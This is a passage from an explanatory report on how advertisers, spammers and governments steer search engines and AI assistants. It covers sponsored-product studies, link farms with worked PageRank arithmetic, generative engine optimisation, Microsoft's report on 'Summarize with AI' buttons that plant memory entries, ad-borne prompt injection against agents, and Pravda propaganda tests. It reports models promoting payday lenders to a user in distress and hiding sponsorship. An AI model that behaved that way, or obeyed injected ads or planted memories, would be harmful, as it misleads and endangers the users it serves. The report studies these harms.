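The title *Just Ask for a Table* overstates the table's effect. The sentence in the last row also includes an instruction to pick the cheapest flight, and on the open-weight models that instruction worked nearly as well without a table. Someone choosing a pushchair or a pension may not want the cheapest one, and the experiment doesn't show that a table alone would help them. People also have to suspect a sponsor before they add the sentence. Still, the user's sentence worked better than an instruction from the operator. With a system prompt to serve only the customer, GPT-4o still recommended the sponsored flight in 26% of trials, down from 45%.

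In another test, the user had already chosen an airline without a sponsorship deal and asked to book with it. GPT-4o still brought up the sponsored alternative in 79 of 100 trials. The main judge found that it failed to make the sponsorship clear in 71% of those. Judges disagreed widely about this kind of concealment, so the 71% figure is less reliable than the first.

The most worrying results came from trials with a user in financial distress. When the system prompt told the models to promote payday lenders, the two OpenAI models did so in all 200 trials and the open-weight models in 958 of 1,000. The count relied on keywords, including "payday loan", so it could include replies that warned against such loans. Maier and colleagues read 30 replies and estimated this error at below 2%, but 30 replies are too few to show that. Even if none of the 30 were miscounted, the error could be nearly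 10%, though the promotion rate would still be very high.

OpenAI's rules would keep an ad away from this user because they exclude conversations that reveal serious financial hardship. They also ban ads for debt settlement, though approved firms may advertise personal loans. But these rules cover only advertising in ChatGPT, and a lender that builds its own chatbot on another company's model writes its own system prompt.

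### Choosing a book

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured what people choose, whereas the experiments above measured what models recommend. The researchers asked 2,012 frequent readers to pick an e-book from a real catalogue and randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so readers would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time if nothing steered them toward one.

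Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Afterwards the researchers asked whether the system had favoured any books, and which ones. The last column gives the average share of the books each participant named that were sponsored, with anyone who noticed nothing scored as zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
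|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with an instruction to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with an instruction to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The instruction had a large effect, and moving to a chatbot without it had little effect. The rate was 5.7 points lower with the label, but that difference could be due to chance, so the label may have a modest effect or none. Hiding the intention made the persuasion harder to notice but also weaker.

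In the experiment, the label appeared next to a book that the chatbot went on recommending, so the results don't show that labels are useless. ChatGPT's box also has a label, but OpenAI says the model isn't trying to sell what is in it, which makes the chatbot with neutral descriptions a closer comparison. The results give more support to a rule that keeps sponsors out of a model's instructions than to one that only requires a label.

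The stakes were also low. The book was free, and sponsored books were no worse than the others on average, whereas a real sponsor may pay for promotion because its product is more expensive or worse. Participants could swap their book for $1, and between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the three groups where the chatbot tried to persuade. Most participants who had chosen to keep their book still kept it.

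### Advertisements for software agents

An AI agent is an assistant that carries out a task in several steps, often using outside tools. Many agents reach these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting a model to services such as a hotel search or a company database. If someone asks an agent to find a room in Leeds, a hotel tool's server might return three hotels and a line promoting a fourth. The model reads that line, but the person may see only the final recommendation.

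*Ads for Agents* (November 2026) measures MCP servers that deliver advertisements. As a safeguard, OpenAI keeps the ads in ChatGPT's box out of the model's input, but an ad from a tool arrives in the same text as the user's request and the hotel prices. Even if the server labels the ad as sponsored, the user finds out only if the model passes the label on, and GPT-4o's record with the airlines suggests that models may not do so.

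Agents can be easy to influence in other ways. Qiu and Mei cite work by Allouah and colleagues in which shopping agents favoured products in certain positions and products the platform endorsed. Sellers could also gain sales by rewording their descriptions, which takes effort but no money.

Advertising also creates a security risk, because it lets strangers pay to put text in front of a model. *Ads for Agents* cites a 2025 study, *AdInject*, that used advertisements to attack agents that browse the web. Exposure to text from outsiders is one of the three conditions that Willison identified behind attacks such as EchoLeak. The other two are access to private data and a way to send it out, so if an agent can also read private files and send messages, a malicious advertisement could trick it into leaking those files.

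## Ranking pages by their links, and the trade in fake links

The florists who bid for "roses" on GoTo.com bought their places in the search results. A florist who didn't want to pay could still hope for a good place among the ordinary results by running a useful page, or by finding out what the search engine's software counted (mostly words, in the mid-1990s) and supplying more of it.

### Ranking by words

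A search engine copies pages using a program called a crawler, which follows links across the web. Another program builds an index, which lists every word along with the pages that contain it. When someone types "camera case", the engine looks up both words and decides which matching pages to show first. Early engines put a page near the top if the search words made up much of its text.

Researchers had developed this method on small collections, such as scientific papers and news stories, whose writers were not competing to rank highly in search results. It worked badly on the web even when nobody was cheating. In *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, Brin and Page describe a search for "Bill Clinton" on a major engine that returned a page with only a picture and the words "Bill Clinton Sucks". The engine scored the page highly because two of its three words matched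 the search.

Many people cheated to get visitors from search engines. *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) describes the crude trick now known as keyword stuffing. A pornography site adds thousands of unrelated words to its home page in a colour that makes them invisible, and the search engine indexes them and sends the site people who were looking for something else. Many engines also gave extra weight to words in a site's address, so spammers invented thousands of addresses such as buy-nikon-d100-d70-lens-case.camerasx.com, all leading to one computer. Page authors could also attach hidden descriptions, called metadata, to help search engines classify a page, but according to Brin and Page, metadata had largely failed because people abused any text that readers didn't see.

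In November 1997, only one of the four leading commercial search engines returned its own page in the first ten results for its own name. People would look only at the first few dozen results, however many pages matched a search. The share of web servers with .com addresses had grown from 1.5% in 1993 to over 60% in 1997, so more site owners had a motive to cheat.

Yahoo avoided the problem by employing people to sort websites into a directory. Brin and Page thought such lists worked well for popular subjects but were subjective, expensive and slow to improve, and could not cover obscure topics. Their own method also relied on human judgement, but took it from the links between pages instead of from paid staff.

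### A link as a vote

Scientists often judge a paper by how many later papers cite it, and Brin and Page, then at Stanford University, applied the same idea to links. Unlike the words on a page, the links to it are chosen by people other than its author. Most search engines made little use of links at the time, so people had little reason to add one except that their readers might want to see the page, which made a link a fairly honest recommendation.

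Simply counting the votes would not have worked for long, because anyone can make a thousand pages that all link to one. Google's method, PageRank, gives a vote more weight when it comes from a page that has a high score itself, and less weight when that page links to many others:

```
PR(i) = (1 - d)/N  +  d x [ sum of PR(j)/L(j), over every page j that links to i ]
```

Here N is the number of pages on the web, L(j) is the number of links on page j, and d is a constant that Brin and Page usually set to 0.85. Each page divides 85% of its score equally among the pages it links to. Every page also gets a small fixed amount, 0.15/N, even if nobody links to it.

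The definition looks circular, because each score depends on other scores. In practice the computer gives every page the same score to start with, applies the formula to all of them, and repeats this until the numbers settle. Brin and Page could do it for 26 million pages in a few hours on a medium-sized workstation. On a web of only three pages, the result looks like this:

```
Links:   A -> B,   A -> C,   B -> C,   C -> A

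PR(A) = 0.05 + 0.85 x PR(C)                 = 0.388
PR(B) = 0.05 + 0.85 x PR(A)/2               = 0.215
PR(C) = 0.05 + 0.85 x (PR(A)/2 + PR(B))     = 0.397
```

A and B have one incoming link each, but A scores almost twice as high because its link comes from C, the highest-scoring page, which links to no other page. B's link comes from A and carries half of A's vote.

Brin and Page also explain the score using a "random surfer", who keeps clicking links at random but now and then gets bored and starts again on a random page. A page's PageRank is the chance of finding the surfer there at any moment. The 1998 paper makes two small errors here, neither of which affects the order of the pages. It gives the first term as 1 − d instead of (1 − d)/N, which makes the scores add up to N, not to one as it states. It also calls d the chance that the surfer gets bored, when d is the chance that the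 surfer keeps clicking links.

Google combined PageRank with other evidence, such as how close together the search words appeared and how large the type was. It also treated the text of a link as a description of the page it pointed to. This helped people find images and other files with no text, and link text often describes a page better than the page itself does. But it also let people who agreed on an insult attach it to someone else's page by using it as their link text, a prank known as a Google bomb.

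### How a link farm works

PageRank can be exploited because it gives every page a fixed amount, 0.15/N, just for existing, and anyone can create pages cheaply. A link farm is a group of pages whose links pass these small amounts to a single page.

Suppose a camera shop wants to promote its page T. It creates k farm pages, each with a single link, to T, and T links back to all of them. Ignoring the score that the wider web loses at pages without links, and any links from outsiders, the two kinds of page have these scores:

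```
Each farm page:   F = 0.15/N + 0.85 x T/k
Target page:      T = 0.15/N + 0.85 x k x F

Put the first line into the second:

    T = 0.15/N + 0.85 x k x 0.15/N + 0.85 x 0.85 x T

Collect the T terms and simplify:

    T = (1 + 0.85k) / (1.85N)

With k = 100:   T = 86/(1.85N) = 46.5/N
```

A page that nobody links to scores 0.15/N, so a hundred worthless pages have multiplied the shop's score by about 310. All the scores on the web add up to one, so the average is 1/N and the shop's page now scores over 46 times the average. A farm of 10,000 pages would raise its score to about 4,600 times the average.

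Without the links back from T, the farm pages would pass their scores to T only once, and T would have a score of 12.9/N. With them, most of T's score goes out to the farm pages and returns, which multiplies the result by 3.6. *Link Spam Alliances* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2005) proved that, with k farm pages, T's score is highest when the farm pages link only to T, T links only to some or all of them, and any links the spammer gets from outside point to T.

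If two pages match the words "lens case" about equally well, a modest difference in PageRank can decide which comes first. A camera shop could therefore benefit from a link farm of a hundred pages, even though the farm would not raise the shop's PageRank above Yahoo's.

### What a link is worth

Spammers could get more out of their farms by cooperating. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina calculated the effects of connecting two spammers' farms in different ways. The table applies their formulas to a farm of 100 pages and one of 1,000, and gives scores as multiples of the average page's score.

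| Arrangement | Target of the small farm | Target of the large farm |
|---|---|---|
| Farms stay separate | 46.5 | 460 |
| Every farm page links to both targets | 253 | 253 |
| The targets link only to each other | 437 | 500 |

Sharing the farm pages averages the two scores, so the owner of the large farm would never accept it. In the last arrangement both owners gain, because the targets stop sending part of their score back to farm pages that nobody needs to find. But the small farm's target gains more than ninefold, while the large farm's gains about 9%, so the owner of the large farm has a good reason to ask for money. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina mention such deals between a "client" and a "service provider", and write that spammers already used all the techniques they describe.

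Link farms can gain only so much by cooperating, because a group of pages that receives no links from outside has a fixed total score, and an alliance only moves more of it to the targets. If farms of 100 pages join in pairs, each target's score rises from 46.5 to 86 times the average. Adding more farms of the same size doesn't raise it further.

Honest sites could sell links too, because PageRank gave every link on a respected page a value whether or not anybody clicked it. If a magazine's page with a score of 40/N and ten links adds an eleventh for a fee, the buyer's page receives 0.85 × 40/11, or about 3.1/N. That is about as much as it would receive from 24 pages that have no incoming links and one outgoing link each. The magazine's readers probably don't notice the extra link, and the other ten linked pages each lose a little of their score.

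Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina use the term "hijacked links" for links that spammers simply take. In their example, a spammer posts a message with a web address on an unmoderated bulletin board, and the link counts as a vote for the spammer. Blog and forum owners can label such links "nofollow" to tell search engines not to count them as votes. This works well against comment spam, because site owners gain nothing from those links. It is less useful against paid links, because a seller who added the label would remove what the buyer had paid for.

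The general problem is described by Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, which is usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Links measured the quality of pages fairly well as long as people wrote them for readers. Once links could raise a page's rank, some people wrote them for the search engine, and the number of links to a page partly measured those people's effort or budget. The law overstates the problem, since most links still come from people with no interest in rankings. A search engine can go on using links if it finds a way to discount those written to raise a page's rank.

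### Starting from trusted sites

Brin and Page had already suggested a defence. They wrote that if the bored surfer always restarts from a chosen page or group of pages, it can become "nearly impossible" to mislead the system deliberately. Gyöngyi and colleagues at Stanford and Yahoo developed this into a method called TrustRank.

TrustRank changes one term of the formula. PageRank gives every page a fixed 0.15/N, while TrustRank divides the same 0.15 among a small set of sites that a person has checked, called seeds, and gives other sites nothing. Trust then spreads along links as in PageRank and weakens with each step. A link farm's pages start with zero, so a hundred of them still add up to zero unless a site that can be reached from the seeds links to one of them.

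This depends on good sites seldom linking to bad ones, and Gyöngyi and colleagues name two common exceptions. One is the unmoderated message board. The other is the "honey pot", where a spammer publishes something useful, such as a copy of technical documentation, and hides links to spam pages in it. People link to the documentation in good faith, and trust passes through it to the spam pages.

The researchers tested the method on 31 million websites that the search engine AltaVista had collected by August 2003. They looked for seeds among 25,000 sites from which a crawler could easily reach many others. Many of these were spam, often copies of an entire web directory. The researchers dropped every site that no major directory listed, which left about 7,900. They examined the best 1,250 by hand and kept 178, all run by an identifiable institution such as a university, a government body or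 a company.

To test this, they sorted all the sites by PageRank into 20 groups, each with a twentieth of the total score. The top group had only 86 sites and the last had 5 million. Gyöngyi looked at 50 sites from each group, which took weeks, and could classify 748 of the 1,000 as good or spam. The researchers then sorted the sites by TrustRank into groups of the same sizes.

| | Ranked by PageRank | Ranked by TrustRank |
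|---|---|---|
| Spam in the second group from the top | almost 20% | almost none |
| Spam further down | about 50% in groups 9 and 10, where it peaked | 31% in group 11, for example |

PageRank had a reputation for resisting spam, because a score that depends on the whole web changes little when a few links change. The 20% is hard to reconcile with that reputation, since the top two groups together had only 751 of the 31 million sites. The figure rests on at most 50 sites, so the true share could be quite a bit higher or lower, and the same applies to the results for TrustRank. The paper concludes that TrustRank "guarantees" good sites at the top, but a sample of this size can't support that, particularly as one of the method's inventors judged the sites. Still, the difference between the two methods near the top is too large to be luck.

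TrustRank does little to separate good sites from bad ones near the bottom of the ranking. More than 13 million of the 31 million sites had no incoming links, so they received no trust. An honest new site gets no more trust than a new spam site until a trusted site links to it. The choice of seeds also matters. In *Topical TrustRank*, Wu, Goel and Davison pointed out that a small set of seeds may not cover every subject on the web, and that trust tends to favour larger communities. They proposed calculating trust separately for each subject.

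Search companies keep most of their ranking methods secret, partly to keep them from spammers, so outsiders can't tell how much of this any company adopted. The secrecy also makes it difficult to check how well a search engine works, except by collecting and examining its results.

### A year of searching for the best anvil

For *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues studied search results for a year to test users' complaints that they were filling up with junk. They chose searches for product reviews because so much money depends on them. Review sites can earn commissions from affiliate links, which send readers to a shop. Many good reviewers, including the New York Times' Wirecutter, live on this income, but a site that has never handled the products can earn it too if it ranks well.

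The researchers wrote 7,392 searches of the form "best headphones" or "best anvils". They ran them first in August 2022 and then about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023, and saved the top 20 results from Startpage, Bing and DuckDuckGo. Startpage passes searches on to Google, so it stood in for Google. The results from Bing and DuckDuckGo were extremely similar. For comparison, the researchers used ChatNoir, a simple search engine built for research that ranks by words alone and searches a fixed collection of 200 million popular pages.

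| | Startpage (Google) | Bing | DuckDuckGo | ChatNoir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results with affiliate links | 29% | 42% | 41% | 18% |
| Results that were reviews | 54% | 59% | 59% | 39% |
| Spam among the most frequent sites | 9% | 23% | 31% | 3% |
| Mass-produced reviews among the most frequent sites | 16% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| Serious review sites among the most frequent sites | 2% | 3% | 5% | 0% |

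In the collection that ChatNoir searches, only 2.35% of pages had affiliate links. Much of the gap between that and the search engines' figures is expected, because people searching for the best headphones want reviews, and reviews are where affiliate links appear. A more telling difference is that pages near the top of the results had more affiliate links and simpler, more repetitive wording than pages lower down. These are averages over millions of results, so they can't predict where any one page will rank.

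ChatNoir's low spam figure doesn't make it the better search engine. It found fewer reviews and no serious review site, and half of the sites it returned most often were shops. Nobody tries to manipulate it either, because it is a research tool that the public doesn't use. In 1997, when the public used engines that ranked by words, spammers filled the results with junk.

Neither Google nor the spam sites stayed ahead for long. Google changed its ranking software eleven times during the study. Spam sites often disappeared within two weeks of a change, and then other pages with many affiliate links slowly climbed back until the next one. The biggest fall in Google's results came between the first data collection, in August 2022, and the second, in October. Google made two updates in that period, so the researchers can't separate their effects. Bing's most link-heavy pages lost almost 70% of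 their affiliate links between February and August 2023. The researchers could not tell whether Bing had acted against spam or had benefited when Google's changes drove some sites out of business.

Some spammers had acquired sites that already had a reputation. The researchers traced a few of the spam sites through an archive of old web pages and concluded that their original owners had quite likely sold them or lost control of them. Other spam sites began as plausible review sites and then switched overnight to product listings copied from Amazon.

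Google told Fast Company that the study had looked "narrowly at product review content" and so did not reflect the overall quality of its search. That is a fair objection to the study's title, because there is less money to be made from misleading people about other subjects, such as historical dates. It is weaker as a defence of Google's search, since people who are about to buy something have a lot to lose from a bad result. Fortune (2024) noted that Google had done better than Bing and DuckDuckGo, and had the most effective measures against spam.

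Bevendorff and colleagues are a little divided on whether search engines or spammers are ahead. They write early on that search engines seem to be losing the "cat-and-mouse game", but conclude that Google's results contained somewhat less affiliate spam by the end of the year. Both can be true, because the text of the pages grew more repetitive in all three engines while the number of affiliate links fell. The study can't answer the question in its title for the period that matters to most of the people complaining, because it began in August 2022 and has no comparable figures from 2005 or 2012.

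On this evidence Google has held spam to a tolerable level but hasn't defeated it. Fewer than one in ten of the sites that appeared most often in its results were outright spam, even though this kind of search attracts a lot of it. In 1997, by comparison, most of the leading search engines couldn't reliably return their own sites when someone searched for them by name. But the sites that replaced the spam were often only slightly better. Counting mass-produced reviews as well, about a quarter of Google's most frequent sites offered little a reader could rely on, though the two researchers who sorted the sites sometimes disagreed about which were mass-produced and which were magazines. Google also has to keep working to hold this level, because its improvements lasted only until spammers adapted, roughly as one would expect from Goodhart's law for any fixed rule.

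### Rented reputation and the EU inquiry

The most common newcomers among Google's frequent results were magazines, often with a separate section of low-quality reviews. Bevendorff and colleagues took this to suggest that such sections are profitable. Instead of writing the section itself, a publisher can let another company publish pages on its site, where they benefit from a reputation the company could not have earned by itself. People in the trade call this parasite SEO. SEO stands for search engine optimisation, the business of making pages rank higher. The company benefits more from this than it would from a single paid link on the same site.

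Google introduced a policy against it in 2024 as part of broader anti-spam measures. ITIF's *Google’s Spam Policy Change Shows the Costs of DMA Compliance* (2026) gives the example of a respected medical website that hosts a page promoting online casinos. Google's staff could demote such pages by hand, which the company calls a manual action, without changing the ranking of the rest of the site.

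Publishers complained to the European Commission, which opened an investigation on 13 November 2025 under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that requires the largest technology companies, among other things, to treat publishers fairly in search results. The Commission's monitoring suggested that Google was demoting news media and other publishers when their sites included material from commercial partners, according to Eunews (2025). The Commission called such partnerships a "common and legitimate way" for publishers to earn money (JURIST, *EU launches probe into Google’s anti-spam policy*, 2025). Pandu Nayak, the chief scientist of Google Search, called the investigation misguided and without merit, according to LexisNexis, and said Google's anti-spam policy protected people from scams and low-quality content.

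Both sides have a point. A newspaper that publishes a partner's discount codes may be serving its readers, and it may need the money. The casino page on the medical site serves only the casino and the site's owner. Google's policy covers only pages that a site publishes to exploit its good reputation, and that purpose is hard to establish from outside. Gyöngyi and colleagues had the same difficulty in 2004 with groups of sites that linked to one another, because friends and spammers can produce identical patterns of links. In 2025, however, the company making the judgement had its own advertising business, and the companies it judged also depended on advertising.

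In May 2026, Google offered to change the policy, according to Reuters' *Google offers changes to spam policy to avert EU antitrust fine* (2026). Fines for breaking the DMA can reach 10% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) announced the changes on 28 August. Since 30 August, manual actions under the policy have not affected search results for people searching from the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein), though they still demote results everywhere else. Some publishers can also take disputes to mediation.

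Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, welcomed this as a "repeal" of the policy, according to Reuters' *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026). Google calls it an adjustment to enforcement, and its notice supports that description better. For European searches, Google may separate the affected section from the rest of the site, so that over time the section ranks by itself. If Google does this consistently, the casino page will still lose the benefit of the medical site's reputation, but more slowly. The change also covers only manual demotions, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday*, so Google's automatic ranking is unchanged.

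ITIF, a Washington think tank, presents the change as a case of the DMA harming the quality of search. That may prove right, but nobody has yet published measurements. Google now applies different rules to the same search in Dublin and in London, so researchers could run the searches from the 2022 study in both cities and compare how many rented pages appear. The Commission has said that it will monitor how Google applies the new policy.

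## Content written to steer AI answers and AI browsers

Software now reads many of the pages that rank well in a search, often before any person does. An AI assistant asked about recent news or an unfamiliar product usually searches the web, reads a few pages and writes a summary with links to them. Anyone with a website can try to influence that summary without paying the AI company, unlike the companies that buy ads in ChatGPT.

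### Where outsiders can push

Suppose a parent asks an assistant for a pushchair that fits in a small flat. Outsiders have several chances to influence the answer, some of them long before the parent asks.

| Stage | What happens | How an outsider can influence it |
|---|---|---|
| Training, months earlier | The model learns from a huge collection of web pages | Publish a lot of text |
| Memory | The assistant's software adds saved facts about the parent to the question | Get a favourable note into the memory |
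| Search | The software turns the question into one or more searches | Make a page rank well |
| Selection | The software keeps a few of the pages that come back | Make a page match the question closely |
| Writing | The model reads those pages and writes an answer with links | Word the page so that the model uses it |

The last three stages follow the description in *GEO* (Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues, 2023). Martinez (2026) adds that the software may answer without searching, in which case only training and memory matter (*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies).

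Ranking by links gives some protection at the search stage, but much less once the page is in the model's input. The model then works mainly from the words on the page, all of which the page's author chose. Search engines had a similar weakness in 1997, when they ranked pages by their words.

### Generative engine optimisation

Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means writing or arranging web content so that AI assistants cite or recommend it. Aggarwal and colleagues introduced the term in November 2023 and ran the first large test. They collected 10,000 questions, gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the top five Google results for each one, and had it write five answers per question. Then they had a language model rewrite one of the five pages in nine separate ways and compared the new answers with the old.

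An AI answer has no list of ten results to climb, so the researchers needed another measure of prominence. Their main one counts the words in the sentences that cite a page and gives more weight to earlier sentences, on the assumption that people read the beginning more carefully. For an invented answer of three sentences, it works like this:

```
weight = e^(-sentence number / number of sentences)

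Sentence   Cites    Words   Weight   Words x weight   Share
1          Page A     30     0.72         21.5          43%
2          Page B     20     0.51         10.3          20%
3          Page C     50     0.37         18.4          37%
```

Because Page C's sentence comes last, it gets a smaller share than Page A even though it supplies half the words. The next table shows how some of the rewriting methods changed a page's average share.

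| Change to the page | Average share of the answer |
|---|---|
| None | 19.3% |
| More keywords from the question | 17.7% |
| Citations to other sources | 24.6% |
| More fluent writing | 24.7% |
| Statistics | 25.2% |
| Quotations | 27.2% |

Keyword stuffing, which had worked on the search engines of the 1990s, slightly lowered the share. Adding quotations raised it from 19.3% to 27.2%, a 41% increase, which is the main source of the claim that GEO can raise visibility by "up to 40%".

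Martinez complains that people often repeat the 40% as a promise of ranking highly in ChatGPT. The researchers gave the page to the model themselves, so they didn't test whether an assistant would have found it, and nobody measured clicks. They also tried their methods on Perplexity, a commercial AI search service, where the largest gain was 37% on a score that a language model assigned and 22% on the word measure. That test had only 200 examples, and the researchers uploaded the pages as files.

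The experiment also had no strong check on whether the rewritten pages were accurate. The language model that rewrote them could have invented the statistics that made them more prominent, and a site owner could do the same.

The gains came at other pages' expense, since the five shares always add up to 100%. Adding citations to the page that Google had ranked fifth more than doubled its share, while adding them to the top page cut its share by about 30%. This might help small sites compete with large ones for a while, but the five pages can't all gain by adding citations.

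### What still works

Simple recipes have done less well in later tests. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested methods for rewriting content on question answering and product recommendations, with three subject areas for each and several sites competing. Most of the methods were largely ineffective. Martinez points out that this doesn't refute the 2023 result, because the two studies measured different outcomes. The newer result does weaken the case for applying the same tips to every kind of page.

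Systematic trial and error seems to work better. *E-GEO* (2025) matched 13,746 long shopping questions with Amazon listings and tested fifteen hand-written sets of rewriting instructions on five AI engines. An automated process that repeatedly revised its own instructions beat all fifteen by a wide margin. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) describes software that learns what content an engine tends to favour and rewrites pages to match. It also outperformed earlier methods, without making the engine's answers worse for users. If these results hold outside the laboratory, GEO will favour companies that can afford to run thousands of test questions over shopkeepers who follow a list of tips.

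*E-GEO* also describes a simple defence. When the researchers added a clause to the engine's instructions about flagging questionable content, overt manipulation began to hurt the seller, and the automated process shifted towards non-manipulative prose. The benefit might not last in a real engine, where sellers would look for wording that escapes the flag, as Goodhart's law suggests.

Almost all of this research starts from pages the engine has already retrieved. *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) describes this as the standard way to compare methods, because it keeps changes in the search results from confusing the comparison. The design is sensible, but it leaves out whether the engine finds a page in the first place, which matters most to an unknown site. Martinez found no technique with a stable effect, over time and across platforms, on whether engines find a page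 or on what users do afterwards. Rewriting a page to attract citations can make it harder to find. The two things that helped most reliably were relevance to the question and a position near the front of the pages the model reads. Good search engine optimisation already aimed at something close to these.

Site owners also have trouble telling whether their changes worked. Martinez cites a study that asked four engines the same questions over 45 days. When two answers to the same question were compared, typically only about 40% of the sites linked in either answer appeared in both. The overlap was about the same when the question was repeated within a day. A consultant who checks once before a rewrite and once after could easily mistake this variation for success. The study used a small set of Swiss questions, so the exact figure may not apply elsewhere.

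Much of GEO is harmless, since readers also like clear figures and good quotations. Martinez would distinguish optimisation from manipulation by asking whether the new text is true, keeps the page's meaning, discloses what it is and contains no hidden instructions.

### Buttons that write to the assistant's memory

Many websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in, usually for a summary of the page. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that some companies add a second request, which tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. The visitor may not notice the second request.

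Microsoft's security researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies, in industries including health, finance and law. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. A financial blog asked to be the assistant's main source on cryptocurrency in future conversations, and the most aggressive companies inserted whole paragraphs of advertising copy. Ready-made tools for adding such buttons are freely available, and their makers promote them as a way to grow through AI search.

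If the assistant saves the note, it is stored with the user's real preferences, such as the nut allergy, and can affect any later conversation on the subject. Microsoft compares the technique to adware because it stays with the user, arrives without informed consent and keeps promoting the same brand. A planted memory is harder to notice than the windows adware opened, because it produces only a recommendation that sounds like all the others.

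Microsoft's report counts attempts but gives no success rate. The effect varied between assistants and changed over time, and in several cases behaviour that people had reported in Copilot no longer occurred when Microsoft tested it. The count probably misses many buttons that exist only on web pages, because the researchers looked only at links in email. The report shows that ordinary companies are trying to bias assistants, but not how many users have ended up with a biased one.

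Microsoft's safeguards include filters for known kinds of injected requests and software that separates the user's instructions from outside content. This separation is hard to apply here because the request arrives in the box where the user types and looks like the user's own words. An assistant could instead ask the user before it saves anything that came from a link.

Users can also open the settings and delete an unfamiliar company from their saved memories, but they have to think of looking.

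### The Pravda network

Governments also have an interest in what assistants tell people. In February 2024 VIGINUM, a French government agency that monitors foreign interference online, exposed a network of over 190 websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda in several languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which summarises the case, describes a language model whose developers kept these sites out of its training data. The network, usually called Pravda, published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, but some of its pages have only about 1,000 visitors a month, according to DW.

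Because the network published so much text for so few readers, researchers suspected that the text was meant for software, a tactic they call LLM grooming. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a conference there in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims from the network. The chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time, according to *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025). The report attracted wide attention and prompted several attempts to check it.

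Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for choosing obscure ones designed to get past the chatbots' safeguards, and for counting some answers as failures even though they had flagged the claim as false. In their own test, they put 13 questions to four chatbots, running four copies of each in Manchester and four in Bern, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four linked to a Pravda site, but only four of them used the link to back up the claim. About a third of the other 30 treated the Pravda site as one side in a set of "conflicting reports", which is less reassuring.

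Nearly all the Pravda links came in answers to very specific questions that matched stories on the network's own sites. Alyukov and colleagues therefore blame "data voids", which are topics that reliable sources barely cover. When an assistant searches for such a topic, it finds the propaganda because there is little else. But their sample was small, and they ran the test almost seven weeks after NewsGuard's report, so AI companies had time to react.

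The two explanations also overlap more than the debate suggests, because a publisher who invents an event creates a data void. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), from the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), gives the example of Volnoye, a Ukrainian village that Russia claimed to have captured. No mainstream outlet had reported the capture because, according to GDI, it had not happened. When the researchers asked a model from the French company Mistral the same question about the village eight times, its answers ranged from finding no evidence of the capture to stating it as fact.

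Several larger tests followed in 2026. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) ("Study") reports a test by the British think tank Demos on claims from a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, automatically generated questions from both Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine.

| Test | Size | Questions | Answers that backed the claims |
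|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025 | 10 chatbots | 15 false claims from the Pravda network | 33%, by a disputed count |
| Alyukov and colleagues, 2025 | 4 chatbots, 416 answers | A mix of well-known and obscure claims | 5% |
| Demos, July 2026 | 5 models, 3,000 answers | Claims from one sanctioned organisation | About 17% |
| GDI, October 2026 | 2 models, 128 answers each | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | About 20% (Claude) and 34% (Mistral) |
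| Greene and Shapiro, 2026 | 5 models, nearly 90,000 answers | 6,000 questions from propaganda and news | Under 10%, and lower for ordinary questions |

The GDI figures combine two results. Claude and Mistral each repeated a contested claim in about 70% of their answers. Of the answers that did so, 28% of Claude's and 48% of Mistral's presented the claim as true.

Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of questions. GDI looked for the worst cases and found them, while Greene and Shapiro included the kind of question people usually ask. Their result is the better guide to what a typical user will see, and it is fairly reassuring. Someone checking an obscure rumour faces a much higher risk, and rumours are a common reason to ask. NewsGuard itself took part in a later test, with the broadcaster NPR, of falsehoods from China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026) reported in *We tested how AI chatbots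 would handle foreign propaganda* that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse.

### State media in plain sight

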